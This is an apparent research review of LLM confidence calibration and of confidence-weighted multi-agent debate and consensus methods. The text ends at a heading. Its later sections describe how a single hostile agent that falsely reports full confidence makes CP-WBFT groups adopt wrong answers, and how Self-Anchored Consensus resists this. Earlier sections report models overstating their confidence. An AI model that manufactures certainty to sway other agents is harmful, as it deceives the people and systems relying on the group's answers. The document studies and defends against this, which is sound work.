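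To test whether the second direction controls the stated number, they changed the model's activations, a technique called steering. They asked the model for its confidence on the same question with 11 different notes in the prompt, which pushed it towards caution or certainty. They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the average activations for reports below 25% from the average for reports above 75%. Adding this vector while Mistral-7B rated itself on mathematics problems raised its average report from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%.

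Finally, they combined the two parts. For each question, they used the first weighted sum to predict the model's accuracy, then used a curve fitted in advance to find the amount of steering that would produce that number. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

These are large gains, but all three models are small, and the final confidence is an average over 50 generations. The method also needs access to the model's internals. An operator with that access could skip the steering and weight the agent's vote by the predicted accuracy. However, the method makes one prediction per question, so a right attempt and a wrong one would get the same weight.

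### Confidence under opposition

In the tests described so far, models answered alone. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, paired ten models in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one it privately stated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' numbers should average 50 even if one debater is much stronger.

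In three further set-ups, each model debated a copy of itself and its prompt said that the opponent was equally capable.

| Debate | After opening speech | After closing speech | Debates with both sides at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies that see each other's numbers | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies told their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

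Confidence rose in every set-up, even when the prompt had given the right answer. AI judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so a copy on that side could reasonably report more than 50%, but its opponent should then have reported less than 50%. Timing may explain part of the optimism, because each debater stated its confidence after writing its own speech for the round but before seeing the other side's.

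People are overconfident too. In an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, US college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. When prompted to think through how the opponent could win, the models raised their confidence only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

Each side in a policy debate has to defend the position it was given and tries to win, whereas agents in a cooperative debate are looking for the right answer and can change their minds. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models. The nearest later evidence is *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two models debated questions about cause and effect. A model that kept its answer after criticism did not become less confident, and one that switched usually became more confident. Some of this could be justified, because agreement with a second model is evidence. Debate also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker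 had given with a confidence above 90%.

### Training a model to report honestly

A more lasting remedy is to reward calibrated confidence during training. One method, RLCR, gives the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of its stated confidence. The model therefore does best by reporting its confidence honestly, which earns an expected reward of p² when its probability of being right is p. Because this reward rises with p, the model cannot do better by giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

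Wang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics. They then added a preparatory stage of their own, CalibSFT.

| | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects | Discrimination, mathematics | Discrimination, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
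| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics but helped less elsewhere. Before training, the model almost never stated low confidence, so there were few low numbers to reward, and Wang and colleagues think this limited RLCR's effect. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

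CalibSFT first trains the model on its own past answers, each with a corrected confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model answered a question correctly in 60% of its attempts, a right answer gets 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of answers at each level of confidence, so the model also learns to state low confidence.

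The gain in discrimination from RLCR is a little uncertain, because discrimination does not rise in Wang and colleagues' plot of the training run. Like any proper scoring rule, RLCR's reward may not keep agents honest if they also compete for influence over a group.

### What a mapping can and cannot repair

An operator who cannot retrain an agent can still recalibrate its stated confidence, and this can help even when the numbers are far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average forecast on the 87 that counted was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Yet it settled three of the eight problems it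 had rated in the 80s and only two of the 42 it had rated in the 50s, and its discrimination was 0.71.

Replacing each forecast with the share of problems the model settled among those with forecasts in the same ten-point band lowers the Brier score to about 0.083. This figure is optimistic because it uses the same 87 problems to fit the mapping and to score it. Reporting 10% every time would score 0.093, so nearly all the improvement comes from correcting the overall level of the forecasts.

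Poor discrimination is harder to fix. A mapping could turn GPT-5.6-sol's 98 into 83 on Sánchez's financial questions, but its 21 wrong answers would still have nearly the same confidence as its 102 right ones. The hard-easy effect also means that a mapping fitted on easy questions may raise an agent's confidence, which is the wrong correction for hard questions.

All these tests compare one model's answers to different questions, whereas a vote compares different models' answers to the same question. An agent that becomes less confident on hard questions helps a vote little if its peers do the same. It matters more that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy for every agent, and it often does not. Among answers with a confidence of 90 or more in Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6-sol reported 98.5 on average and was right 83% of the time, while Fable 5 reported 94.5 and was right 95% of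 the time. Log-odds weights based on those reports would be 4.2 for GPT-5.6-sol and 2.8 for Fable 5, although their accuracies justify 1.6 and 2.9. ReConcile's table would give both a weight of 0.8, but if GPT-5.6-sol reported 100, it would again outvote the more accurate model.

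## Debates in which agents see each other's confidence

ReConcile's agents could see each other's confidence during the discussion, but there was no sign that this helped them. Several later systems depend on shared confidence to make unsure agents defer to surer ones before any vote. This requires agents to notice the confidence numbers, and a given number to mean about the same thing whichever agent reports it.

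### Two people looking for a faint signal

Part of the inspiration comes from an experiment in *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), which tested pairs of volunteers on a visual task. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes the task. Each volunteer saw two displays of six striped patches, one after the other. In one display, one patch had a slightly different contrast from the rest, and each volunteer said which display it was in. If the two disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

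Pairs with similar ability did better together than the better member did alone, but pairs with very different abilities did worse than their better member. Bahrami and colleagues explained both results with one model. Each person conveys how strong an impression was compared with the noise in their own vision, and the pair goes with the stronger impression. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive the two people are to small differences in contrast, the pair's sensitivity is

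(s₁ + s₂) / √2.

Two equally good observers therefore do 41% better together than either does alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair is still 6% better than its better member, but at 0.3 times the sensitivity it is 8% worse. The break-even ratio is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Below that ratio, the pair does worse because it treats equally strong impressions alike, even though the weaker observer's are less reliable.

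Later research on people points to the same difficulty. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* notes that the same expression of confidence can mean very different things for different people. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, pairs keep following the more confident member even when confidence is misleading, and then do worse than one person would alone.

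### DebUnc: telling an agent or redirecting its attention

In *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024), three copies of a small model debate for three rounds and then take a majority vote. After each round, a program computes each agent's uncertainty from its token probabilities, rather than asking the agent to state its confidence. The measure that worked best was average entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. The program then passes each agent's uncertainty to the other agents in one of two ways.

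One way to share confidence is to write a score from 1 to 10 next to each agent's reply. The program takes the inverse of each agent's uncertainty and rescales the results so that they average 5. Uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 become scores of 7, 4 and 4. Doubling all three uncertainties would produce the same scores, so an agent can see only how confident its peers are relative to one another.

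The other way changes the receiving model's attention without giving it the uncertainties as numbers. When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the new one. DebUnc multiplies the weights on each agent's reply by the inverse of that agent's uncertainty, then rescales them so that the replies together get as much attention as before. If each of the three replies had a weight of 0.1, the uncertainties above would change the weights to 0.15, 0.075 and 0.075. The method worked best when the program also rescaled an agent's attention to its own earlier reply.

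Yoffe and colleagues also tested a perfect measure of uncertainty, which used the answer key, to find out how much a better measure would help. In the text version, it gave every right reply a 10 and every wrong reply a 1.

| Average accuracy | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Debate without confidence | 53% | 63% |
| Entropy, as text | 54% | 63% |
| Entropy, through attention | 55% | 64% |
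| Perfect measure, as text | 57% | 67% |
| Perfect measure, through attention | 67% | 72% |

With entropy, the gains were at most two points, close to the margin of error. Entropy's discrimination averaged only about 0.63, so there was little information to pass on. With a perfect measure, agents whose prompts marked every reply as right or wrong gained only four points, while redirecting their attention produced gains of 14 and 9 points. The small models evidently made poor use of a written score even when it was flawless. *Lost in Communication* describes a related loss, in which an uncertainty signal weakens when one agent relays another's reply.

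Redirecting attention is only possible with access to the model's code. It would presumably also make agents follow misplaced confidence more closely, because it strengthens any confidence signal it receives, accurate or not.

### ConfMAD: calibrating each agent first

Written confidence scores did better in ConfMAD, a system Lin and Hooi (2025) present in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*. Its debates pair GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with either Meta's Llama-3.1-70B or Microsoft's Phi-4. Both agents answer alone and then take turns for two rounds. Each reply includes a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the prompt includes an instruction, in capital letters, to pay special attention to these scores. At the end, the system takes the more confident agent's answer. *Does interaction matter?* reports that two people can do better than one under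 the same rule, even if they don't discuss their answers.

The score is either stated confidence or token-probability confidence for the final answer, averaged in a way that does not penalize long answers. Before passing it on, ConfMAD recalibrates it with a mapping fitted to that agent's graded answers on 200 to 1,000 other questions from the same benchmark. Lin and Hooi compared three kinds of mapping:

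- Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, A and B. A score s becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B)). With A = 4 and B = −2.6, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.77 and 0.80 becomes 0.65.
- Histogram binning divides the scale into bands and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its band.
- Temperature scaling works only on token probabilities. It divides the model's raw scores for the possible tokens by a fitted number before turning them into probabilities. With two options and a divisor of 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81.

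The table gives the average gain in accuracy over the same debate without confidence, across both pairs and four benchmarks.

| Mapping | Token-probability confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Platt scaling | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Histogram binning | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.0 | |

Adding confidence to ConfMAD changes both the discussion and how the system settles a disagreement between its two agents. Without confidence, it picks one agent's answer at random, and with confidence, it picks the more confident agent's answer. But the discussion must account for most of the gain, because the agents' own final answers also improved, by 3.3 points on average with stated confidence and Platt scaling. ConfMAD's agents have different knowledge, unlike DebUnc's three copies of one model, so a confidence score can convey more.

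The agents did not always report each other's scores accurately. In a debate about the crops of ancient China, GPT-4o-mini adopted its partner's correct answer and later cited the partner's "high confidence score of 92", although the partner had reported 85 and 84.

An unequal pair could also do worse than its stronger member, as in the human experiment. On a set of long arithmetic problems, Phi-4 scored 76.0% alone and GPT-4o-mini 62.8%. Their best debate with shared confidence scored 74.8%, above the 69.3% they scored without it but still below Phi-4 alone.

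### Why plain debate stays flat on average

ConfMAD's results do not explain why sharing confidence should help. One explanation starts from the finding by Choi and colleagues that debate among similar agents leaves their expected belief in the right answer unchanged. In their model, each agent keeps a count for each answer. Suppose five agents debate a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. An agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of its counts, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. In each round, the agent reads all five replies, including its own, and adds 1 to the matching count for each.

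If three replies are right and two are wrong, the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief stays at 0.6. All five replies are right 7.8% of the time, which raises the belief to 0.8, and all five are wrong 1% of the time, which lowers it to 0.3. The expected belief is still 0.6, because the total count always rises to 10 and the expected number of right replies is 5 × 0.6 = 3, which gives (3 + 3) / 10 = 0.6. The same calculation applies to the next round, whatever the belief is by then. Mathematicians call a process a martingale when its expected next value equals its current value.

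In this example, debate even makes the group's vote slightly less accurate. Before the debate, a majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five agents share a belief that may have moved up or down, and the vote is right 66.7% of the time on average. The vote is less accurate because the agents have started to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

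The model's agents only count answers, so it leaves out any benefit from recognizing sound reasoning.

### How confidence makes belief rise

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes one step of the counting model so that an agent adds the confidence that came with each reply, instead of adding 1.

Suppose agents report 0.8 when they are right and 0.4 when they are wrong, and the counts for the right and wrong answers start at 3 and 2, so belief in the right answer starts at 3 / 5 = 0.6. After a round with three right replies and two wrong ones, the count for the right answer is 3 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 and the count for the wrong answer is 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.8. Belief in the right answer is then 5.4 / 8.2 = 0.659. Averaged over all the ways the round could go, it is 0.655, so belief tends to rise. A process whose expected next value is never below its current value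 is called a submartingale.

Zhu and colleagues' theorem states that debate is a submartingale, with a strict rise at least some of the time, under these assumptions:

- Every agent reads every reply, and all agents have the same chance of being right.
- Agents update their beliefs by adding confidence to their counts, as above.
- Surer answers are more often right. More exactly, right answers carry a share of the total expected confidence at least as large as their share of the answers, and sometimes a larger one.

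In the example, right answers make up 60% of the replies but carry 75% of the confidence (0.48 out of 0.64).

The published proof wrongly treats the average of a fraction, the confidence on right answers divided by total confidence, as the average of the numerator divided by the average of the denominator. As a result, the theorem can fail in contrived cases. Suppose right answers come with a confidence of 1.0 half the time and 0.01 the other half, while wrong answers always come with 0.49. Right answers then have the higher average confidence, as the theorem requires, but the expected belief falls from 0.6 to about 0.597. The proof would work under the somewhat stronger assumption that right answers exceed any given level of confidence at least as often as wrong answers do. The example with 0.8 and 0.4 meets this assumption.

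### When the surer answer is wrong

The assumption that more confident answers are more often right matters far more than the gap in the proof. The table repeats the calculation with other confidences, keeping each agent's chance of being right at 60% and the starting belief at 0.6.

| Confidence reported | Expected belief after one round |
|---|---|
| None, so every reply counts as 1 | 0.600 |
| 0.8 when right, 0.4 when wrong | 0.655 |
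| 0.4 when right, 0.8 when wrong | 0.543 |
| 0.8 when right, 0.7 when wrong | 0.612 |
| The same, but one of the five agents reports 0.5 when right and 1.0 when wrong | 0.598 |

Swapping the two confidences makes the belief drift towards the wrong answer at about the same speed. In the last row, a single agent turns a rise into a slight fall, although its answers are as accurate as everyone else's. This happens because the other agents report nearly the same confidence whether they are right or wrong, as many real models do. If they reported 0.8 when right and 0.4 when wrong, the same agent would only slow the rise, from 0.655 to 0.630. Agents whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones therefore have some protection, at least against one agent whose answers are no worse than theirs.

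Lin and Hooi looked at disagreements in which one agent was right and the two had different confidences. On the long arithmetic problems, with uncalibrated token probabilities, the right agent was more confident in only 22 of 98 opening disagreements between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4. Platt scaling raised this to 84 of 103. The scaling normally doesn't change how each agent's own answers rank by confidence, so most of the change must come from changing one agent's confidences relative to the other's.

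The link between confidence and correctness can also weaken as a debate goes on. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the correct agent in the same pair was the more confident one in 61% of opening disagreements, but in only 27% of those that remained after one round of debate (27 of 99). With Platt scaling, the share fell less, from 67% to 57%. This is probably because unsure agents with wrong answers give in early, leaving the disagreements in which the wrong agent is confident. If so, confidence would be least reliable in the disagreements that remain when the final answer is chosen.

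The theorem is about identical agents, and these pairs consist of different models, so the figures do not contradict it. But they suggest that a designer cannot rely on the theorem's main assumption without checking it.

### Training agents to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues tried to make the assumption true by training two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models report confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10.

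They began by teaching each model to state its confidence. The model first learned from 5,000 examples. In each, the target confidence was based on how consistently the model had answered that question over repeated attempts. It then practised on 10,000 difficult questions with a reward based on the logarithmic score. If the confidence is w, the score is log(w) for a right answer and log(1 − w) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, but it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong answer scores −0.69 at a confidence of 0.5, −2.3 at 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.99. The questions had to be difficult because the model usually answered easier ones correctly with full confidence, so its attempts hardly differed and there was little to learn from.

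On difficult questions, this training raised discrimination from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.15 for Qwen and from 0.26 to 0.17 for Llama, but accuracy rose by only a point. The published Brier scores after training, 0.046 and 0.069, are too low for models that have this level of discrimination and are right little more than half the time, so they probably measure something other than the gap between confidence and outcome.

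A further stage taught the models to use confidence. In each practice example, the model saw a question and the other agents' replies with their confidences, then had to revise its own answer. The reward gave most weight to a right answer and less to a well-calibrated confidence. At first, the models learned to ignore their peers and print only a final answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This got the models to mention each other again, but a model can write such phrases without weighing anyone's confidence.

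They also tried generating ten opening answers instead of five and keeping the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of debates in which at least one opening answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, with five agents debating for five rounds. The version trained without confidence learned only to work out the best answer from its peers' replies.

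| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Varied start | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied start, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained with confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start, trained with confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Training with confidence beat a plain majority vote by 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama. But this compares trained models with untrained ones, and the training questions came from four of the six benchmarks. The fairest comparison is between the trained versions with and without confidence, both with a varied start. Confidence added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Zhu and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. Their claim that training with confidence consistently beat training without it is too strong, since Llama's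 version without confidence did better on school mathematics and common-sense questions.

Another test started the confidence debate from the opening answers of a plain debate. The trained agents corrected more of the wrong answers and kept more of the right ones. This fits the theorem but does not show that the agents update as the theorem assumes.

The one debate that Zhu and colleagues print in detail suggests that agents sometimes follow a peer's reasoning even when that peer's confidence is low. The question asks for the phase of a Moon that sets at noon. Two agents answered "waning crescent" with confidences of 2 and 3, two answered "full" with 3 each, and one answered "third quarter", which is correct, with 2. Adding up the confidences favours "full", with 6 against 5 for "waning crescent" and 2 for "third quarter". But the debate worked because one of the agents that had said "full"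 read the replies, judged the argument for "third quarter" to be the strongest, and switched to it with a confidence of 8.

### Learning what each agent's confidence is worth

In *Multiagent Protocols with Aggregated Confidence Signals*, Elahi and Di Eugenio (2026) found that confidences from different models and tasks remain hard to compare even after calibration. One possible reason is that an agent can be calibrated over all questions but not over the disputed ones. For example, an agent might report 0.8 on both easy questions, which it always gets right, and disputed ones, which it gets right half the time. That 0.8 can be accurate on average but is far too high on the disputed questions, where confidence matters.

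In this method, two agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning but not each other's confidence, and answer again. This produces four answers, each with a confidence. A separate program then combines the answers and confidences, using settings learned from 195 to 2,354 graded questions, depending on the benchmark.

The simplest version learns a weight for each of the four sources, such as "the first agent before debate". It multiplies the log-odds of each confidence by its source's weight and picks the answer with the highest total. If an agent's confidence after debate is a poor predictor of correctness on some task, the weight for that source can shrink towards zero.

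A more elaborate version keeps each agent's answer after debate only if the agent's log-odds rose by more than a learned threshold, and otherwise goes back to the agent's original answer. It then combines the two agents' confidences as independent evidence. If the agents give the same answer with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the combined confidence is (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90. If they disagree, the more confident agent's answer is chosen, with a confidence of (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

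These results are too confident, because agents that have read each other's reasoning are not independent. Elahi and Di Eugenio therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a learned discount. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median, 0.65, would lower the 0.90 to 0.81 and the 0.63 to 0.59. The discount never changes which answer wins, but it roughly halved the calibration error.

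The tests covered 30 pairs of open models, six on each of five benchmarks. Plain debate lowered the average score by 3.6 points compared with the better agent working alone. It helped on college-level science questions but hurt on the other four benchmarks, which included judging whether a writer supports or opposes something. Taking the more confident agent's answer after debate, as ConfMAD does, lowered the score by 3.7 points when token probabilities were used to measure confidence. This tests only ConfMAD's final step, since the agents had not seen each other's confidence. Combining the agents' answers with learned weights, using their stated confidence, gained 1.3 points over the better agent. But simply skipping the debate whenever the agents already agreed gained 1.0 point, so the learned combination added little accuracy.

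It did more to improve the confidence attached to the group's answer. Elahi and Di Eugenio ranked answers by confidence, dropped the least confident ones step by step, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. By this measure, the more elaborate version typically scored five or six points higher than the better single agent, and a little over two points higher than debating only when the agents disagreed. A group with such confidence scores can pass its doubtful answers to a person or a stronger model. But the learned settings stay fixed, so an agent that reported its confidence honestly on the graded questions and exaggerated it later would keep its influence.

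## One agent that always reports full confidence

Some groups of agents let the most confident member decide outright, instead of just weighting votes by confidence. The clearest example is CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerant consensus), which Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They report that it works when six of seven agents are faulty. In a later test, a single agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0 made it fail.

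### How CP-WBFT chooses an answer

CP-WBFT can measure confidence in two ways. The prompt version asks each agent to end its reply with a number from 0.00 to 1.00. The hidden-layer version computes the number from the model's activations. It averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer, compresses the result to 256 numbers, and passes these to a probe, a small classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. On school mathematics problems, the probes classified 84% to 85% of new answers correctly, with a discrimination of 0.91 to 0.92.

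The group then decides in two steps:

- Each agent compares its confidence with that of its neighbours, the agents whose messages it receives. If a neighbour is more confident, the agent adopts that neighbour's answer.
- A program averages the confidence of the agents behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters matters only if two averages are equal.

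### Six faulty agents out of seven

Classical Byzantine fault-tolerance protocols can tolerate faults in fewer than a third of a group's members, or at most two out of seven. Zheng and colleagues tested the hidden-layer version with six faulty agents out of seven, and the group answered every question correctly in every network they tried.

The test was much easier than this sounds. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per dataset, chosen because a strong model did well on them and a weak one did badly. The "malicious" agents were the weaker model with the same prompts as the honest agent, and nothing in those prompts called for misreporting confidence. In the hidden-layer test, they were six copies of Llama-3-8B alongside one copy of Llama-3.1-8B.

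Before the agents exchanged answers, their average accuracy in that test was exactly one in seven, which is consistent with one strong agent that was always right and six weak ones that were always wrong. The probes only had to score the right answer above the wrong ones. If they did this 92% of the time, they would do it for all ten questions in 43% of such tests.

The prompt version used six "malicious" copies of GPT-3.5-turbo and one GPT-4o-mini. In a fully connected group, where every agent reads every other, 70% of the agents' answers to the mathematics problems were correct before any exchange. Even if GPT-4o-mini was always right, the "malicious" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. After the exchange, the group answered nine of the ten problems correctly, the same number as in a pilot experiment that did not use confidence.

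On ten harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game, the fully connected group gave suitable answers to eight in the pilot but only three when the agents stated their confidence. Ten questions are too few to show that stating confidence did harm, and the results give no evidence that it helped.

No rule based only on answers and confidences could withstand six real saboteurs out of seven agents. They could all give the same wrong answer with the confidence an honest agent would report, and the one honest agent would look like the saboteur. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that such groups are naturally robust. Its agents only had to agree on a number, with no preference about which, but they did not do so reliably even when all of them were honest. A few Byzantine members reduced their success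 further.

### Why one report of 1.0 is enough

Suppose seven agents all read each other's messages. Six give the right answer with a confidence of 0.95, and the seventh gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0. In the first step, each of the six adopts the seventh agent's answer because its confidence is higher. All seven agents now give the same wrong answer, so the second step can only select that answer.

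Removing the first step would not help, because the wrong answer would have an average confidence of 1.0 and the right answer 0.95, however many agents supported the right one. A sparser network would not help either. If the agents form a chain with the hostile agent at one end, only its neighbour switches at first. Even if that neighbour keeps its confidence of 0.95, the wrong answer averages 0.975, which still beats the right answer's 0.95.

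The same property produced the result with six faulty agents, because the rule lets one agent overrule six others whether that agent is right or wrong.

The rule can fail even when every agent is honest, because average confidence doesn't reflect how many agents agree. If six agents are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question and err independently, the odds in favour of an answer they all give are about 47 million to one (19⁶). CP-WBFT scores that answer by its average confidence, 0.95, so a single agent that honestly reports 0.96 for the other answer can override all six.

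Adding the weights instead of averaging them takes agreement into account. With ReConcile's weights, the six agents would win by 4.8 to 1.0. With log-odds weights, they would win by 17.7 to 4.6 if the program capped reports at 0.99. Without that cap, a report of 1.0 would have infinite weight and win.

A small experiment in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that adding up confidences can work when no agent is hostile. GPT-4.1-nano produced 16 outputs for each prompt in eight classification tasks, and weighting each output by its stated confidence from 0 to 10 gave better results than a majority vote. The paper takes this as a sign that the confidences ranked answers usefully, not that they were calibrated. Under this rule, one false report of 10 could not outweigh two honest outputs that gave the same answer at 6 each.

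Under CP-WBFT, the six honest agents could protect themselves by also reporting 1.0. No agent would then have a more confident neighbour, the averages would be equal, and the answer with the most supporters would win. But the confidence reports would no longer carry any information. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) makes the broader point that a system that selects agents by their self-reported confidence cannot distinguish real from manufactured certainty without an independent check.

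### Testing a false 1.0

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompt version of CP-WBFT with a hostile agent. Most groups had four agents running a stronger model, two honest agents running a weaker one, and one hostile agent. The agents exchanged answers for six rounds. In each round, the hostile agent sent a stored answer that a weak model had given to a different kind of question, and reported a confidence of 1.0.

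The table shows accuracy before and after the exchange in fully connected groups. AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school students, and MATH is a collection of similar problems. The HMMT group had three hostile agents and no weaker honest agents.

| Questions | Number | Stronger model | All seven agents | Stronger agents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 30 | GPT-5 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 85% → 17% |
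| AIME 2025 | 30 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 61.9% → 0% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25 | 30 | GPT-5.6-sol | 57.1% → 5.7% | 100% → 10% |
| MATH, second-hardest level | 100 | GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% → 42.3% | 81% → 50% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Qwen3-4B | 56.6% → 45.5% | 68% → 47% |

The most striking result is on HMMT, where the four copies of GPT-5.6-sol each solved all 30 problems alone but were right on only three after the exchange. A simple majority vote on the opening answers would have been right every time, because the four correct agents outnumbered the three hostile ones. This model stated an average confidence of 98.5 out of 100 in Sánchez's test, but under CP-WBFT even that is outweighed by a report of 100.

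The losses on MATH were milder, and the two weaker agents improved from 23% to 49%. After the exchange, both the weaker and the stronger agents were correct about half the time. One explanation is that on about half the problems, an agent with the right answer also reported a confidence of 1.0, so it kept its answer and others copied it. The attack was weaker on MATH-500, where the averages imply that the hostile agent was right about 35% of the time. On the 100 MATH problems, it was almost never right.

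Sparser networks reduced the damage in some cases. On the commonsense questions, average accuracy fell to 37.1% in the sparsest network tested, compared with 14.3% in the fully connected one. On AIME, average accuracy was 21.0% in the sparsest network, but on every problem a majority of the agents still failed to give the right answer.

Adding more hostile agents made little difference. In a smaller run on 30 MATH problems, Lee and colleagues replaced the two weaker agents with hostile ones, one at a time. Average accuracy ended at 31.4% with one hostile agent, 30.5% with two and 34.3% with three. In a group of nine with one hostile agent, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 29.6%.

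The exact figures are uncertain because most of the tests are small. With the same models and one hostile agent, average accuracy ended at 42.3% on 100 MATH problems but 31.4% on the smaller set of 30. There was also no comparison group without a hostile agent, so overconfidence among the honest agents may have caused some of the losses on MATH. It cannot explain the fall from 100% to 10% on HMMT, where every honest agent began with the right answer.

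### Letting the receiver judge

Lee and colleagues' remedy is Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which agents ignore the confidence a sender reports and score the answer themselves. It works as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. Each receiver scores every answer it gets. The prompt tells it to solve the problem independently and then judge the proposed answer.
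4. The receiver finds the neighbours it scored below itself and drops the lowest of them, up to a limit F. The designer sets F to the largest number of unreliable neighbours that an agent should be able to withstand.
5. The receiver reads the remaining answers with the scores it gave them and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer higher-scored answers but keep its own if it believes it is right.

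The agents then score their revised answers and repeat steps 2 to 5. Suppose F is 3 and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It drops the last three and keeps the 0.7. If it had scored its own answer 0.5, it would have dropped only the 0.3 and the 0.1. A hostile agent gains nothing by reporting a confidence of 1.0, since no receiver uses the reported confidence.

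The next table gives SAC's results in fully connected groups, again after six rounds. The last column shows how often a majority vote of all seven agents was right.

| Questions | Stronger agents | Weaker agents | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% → 93% | none | 93.3% |
| MATH, second-hardest level | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% | 80.0% |
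| MATH-500 | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% | 74.4% |

SAC prevented the collapse in every test, a large improvement on CP-WBFT. However, the stronger agents gained from the exchange only on MATH-500, where all the models were small. In the other four tests, they ended between one and seven points lower than they started. On HMMT, SAC produced 28 right answers, while a simple majority vote would have produced 30.

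The results can also depend on when the exchange stops. On the commonsense questions, the stronger agents were right 70.0% of the time after the fifth round and 83.3% after the sixth. On RTE, a larger test of whether one text follows from another, small models' accuracy alternated in the same way, with 68.7% after the fifth round and 79.4% after the sixth. Lee and colleagues' main results use the sixth round, one of the better rounds in both cases.

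SAC also takes many more model calls than having each agent answer once. Lee and colleagues count n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, so seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls instead of seven. This count assumes that an agent scores all the answers in a single call, but the scoring prompt they print covers only one answer. With a separate call for each score, a fully connected group of that size would need about 350 calls.

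### How many links the network needs

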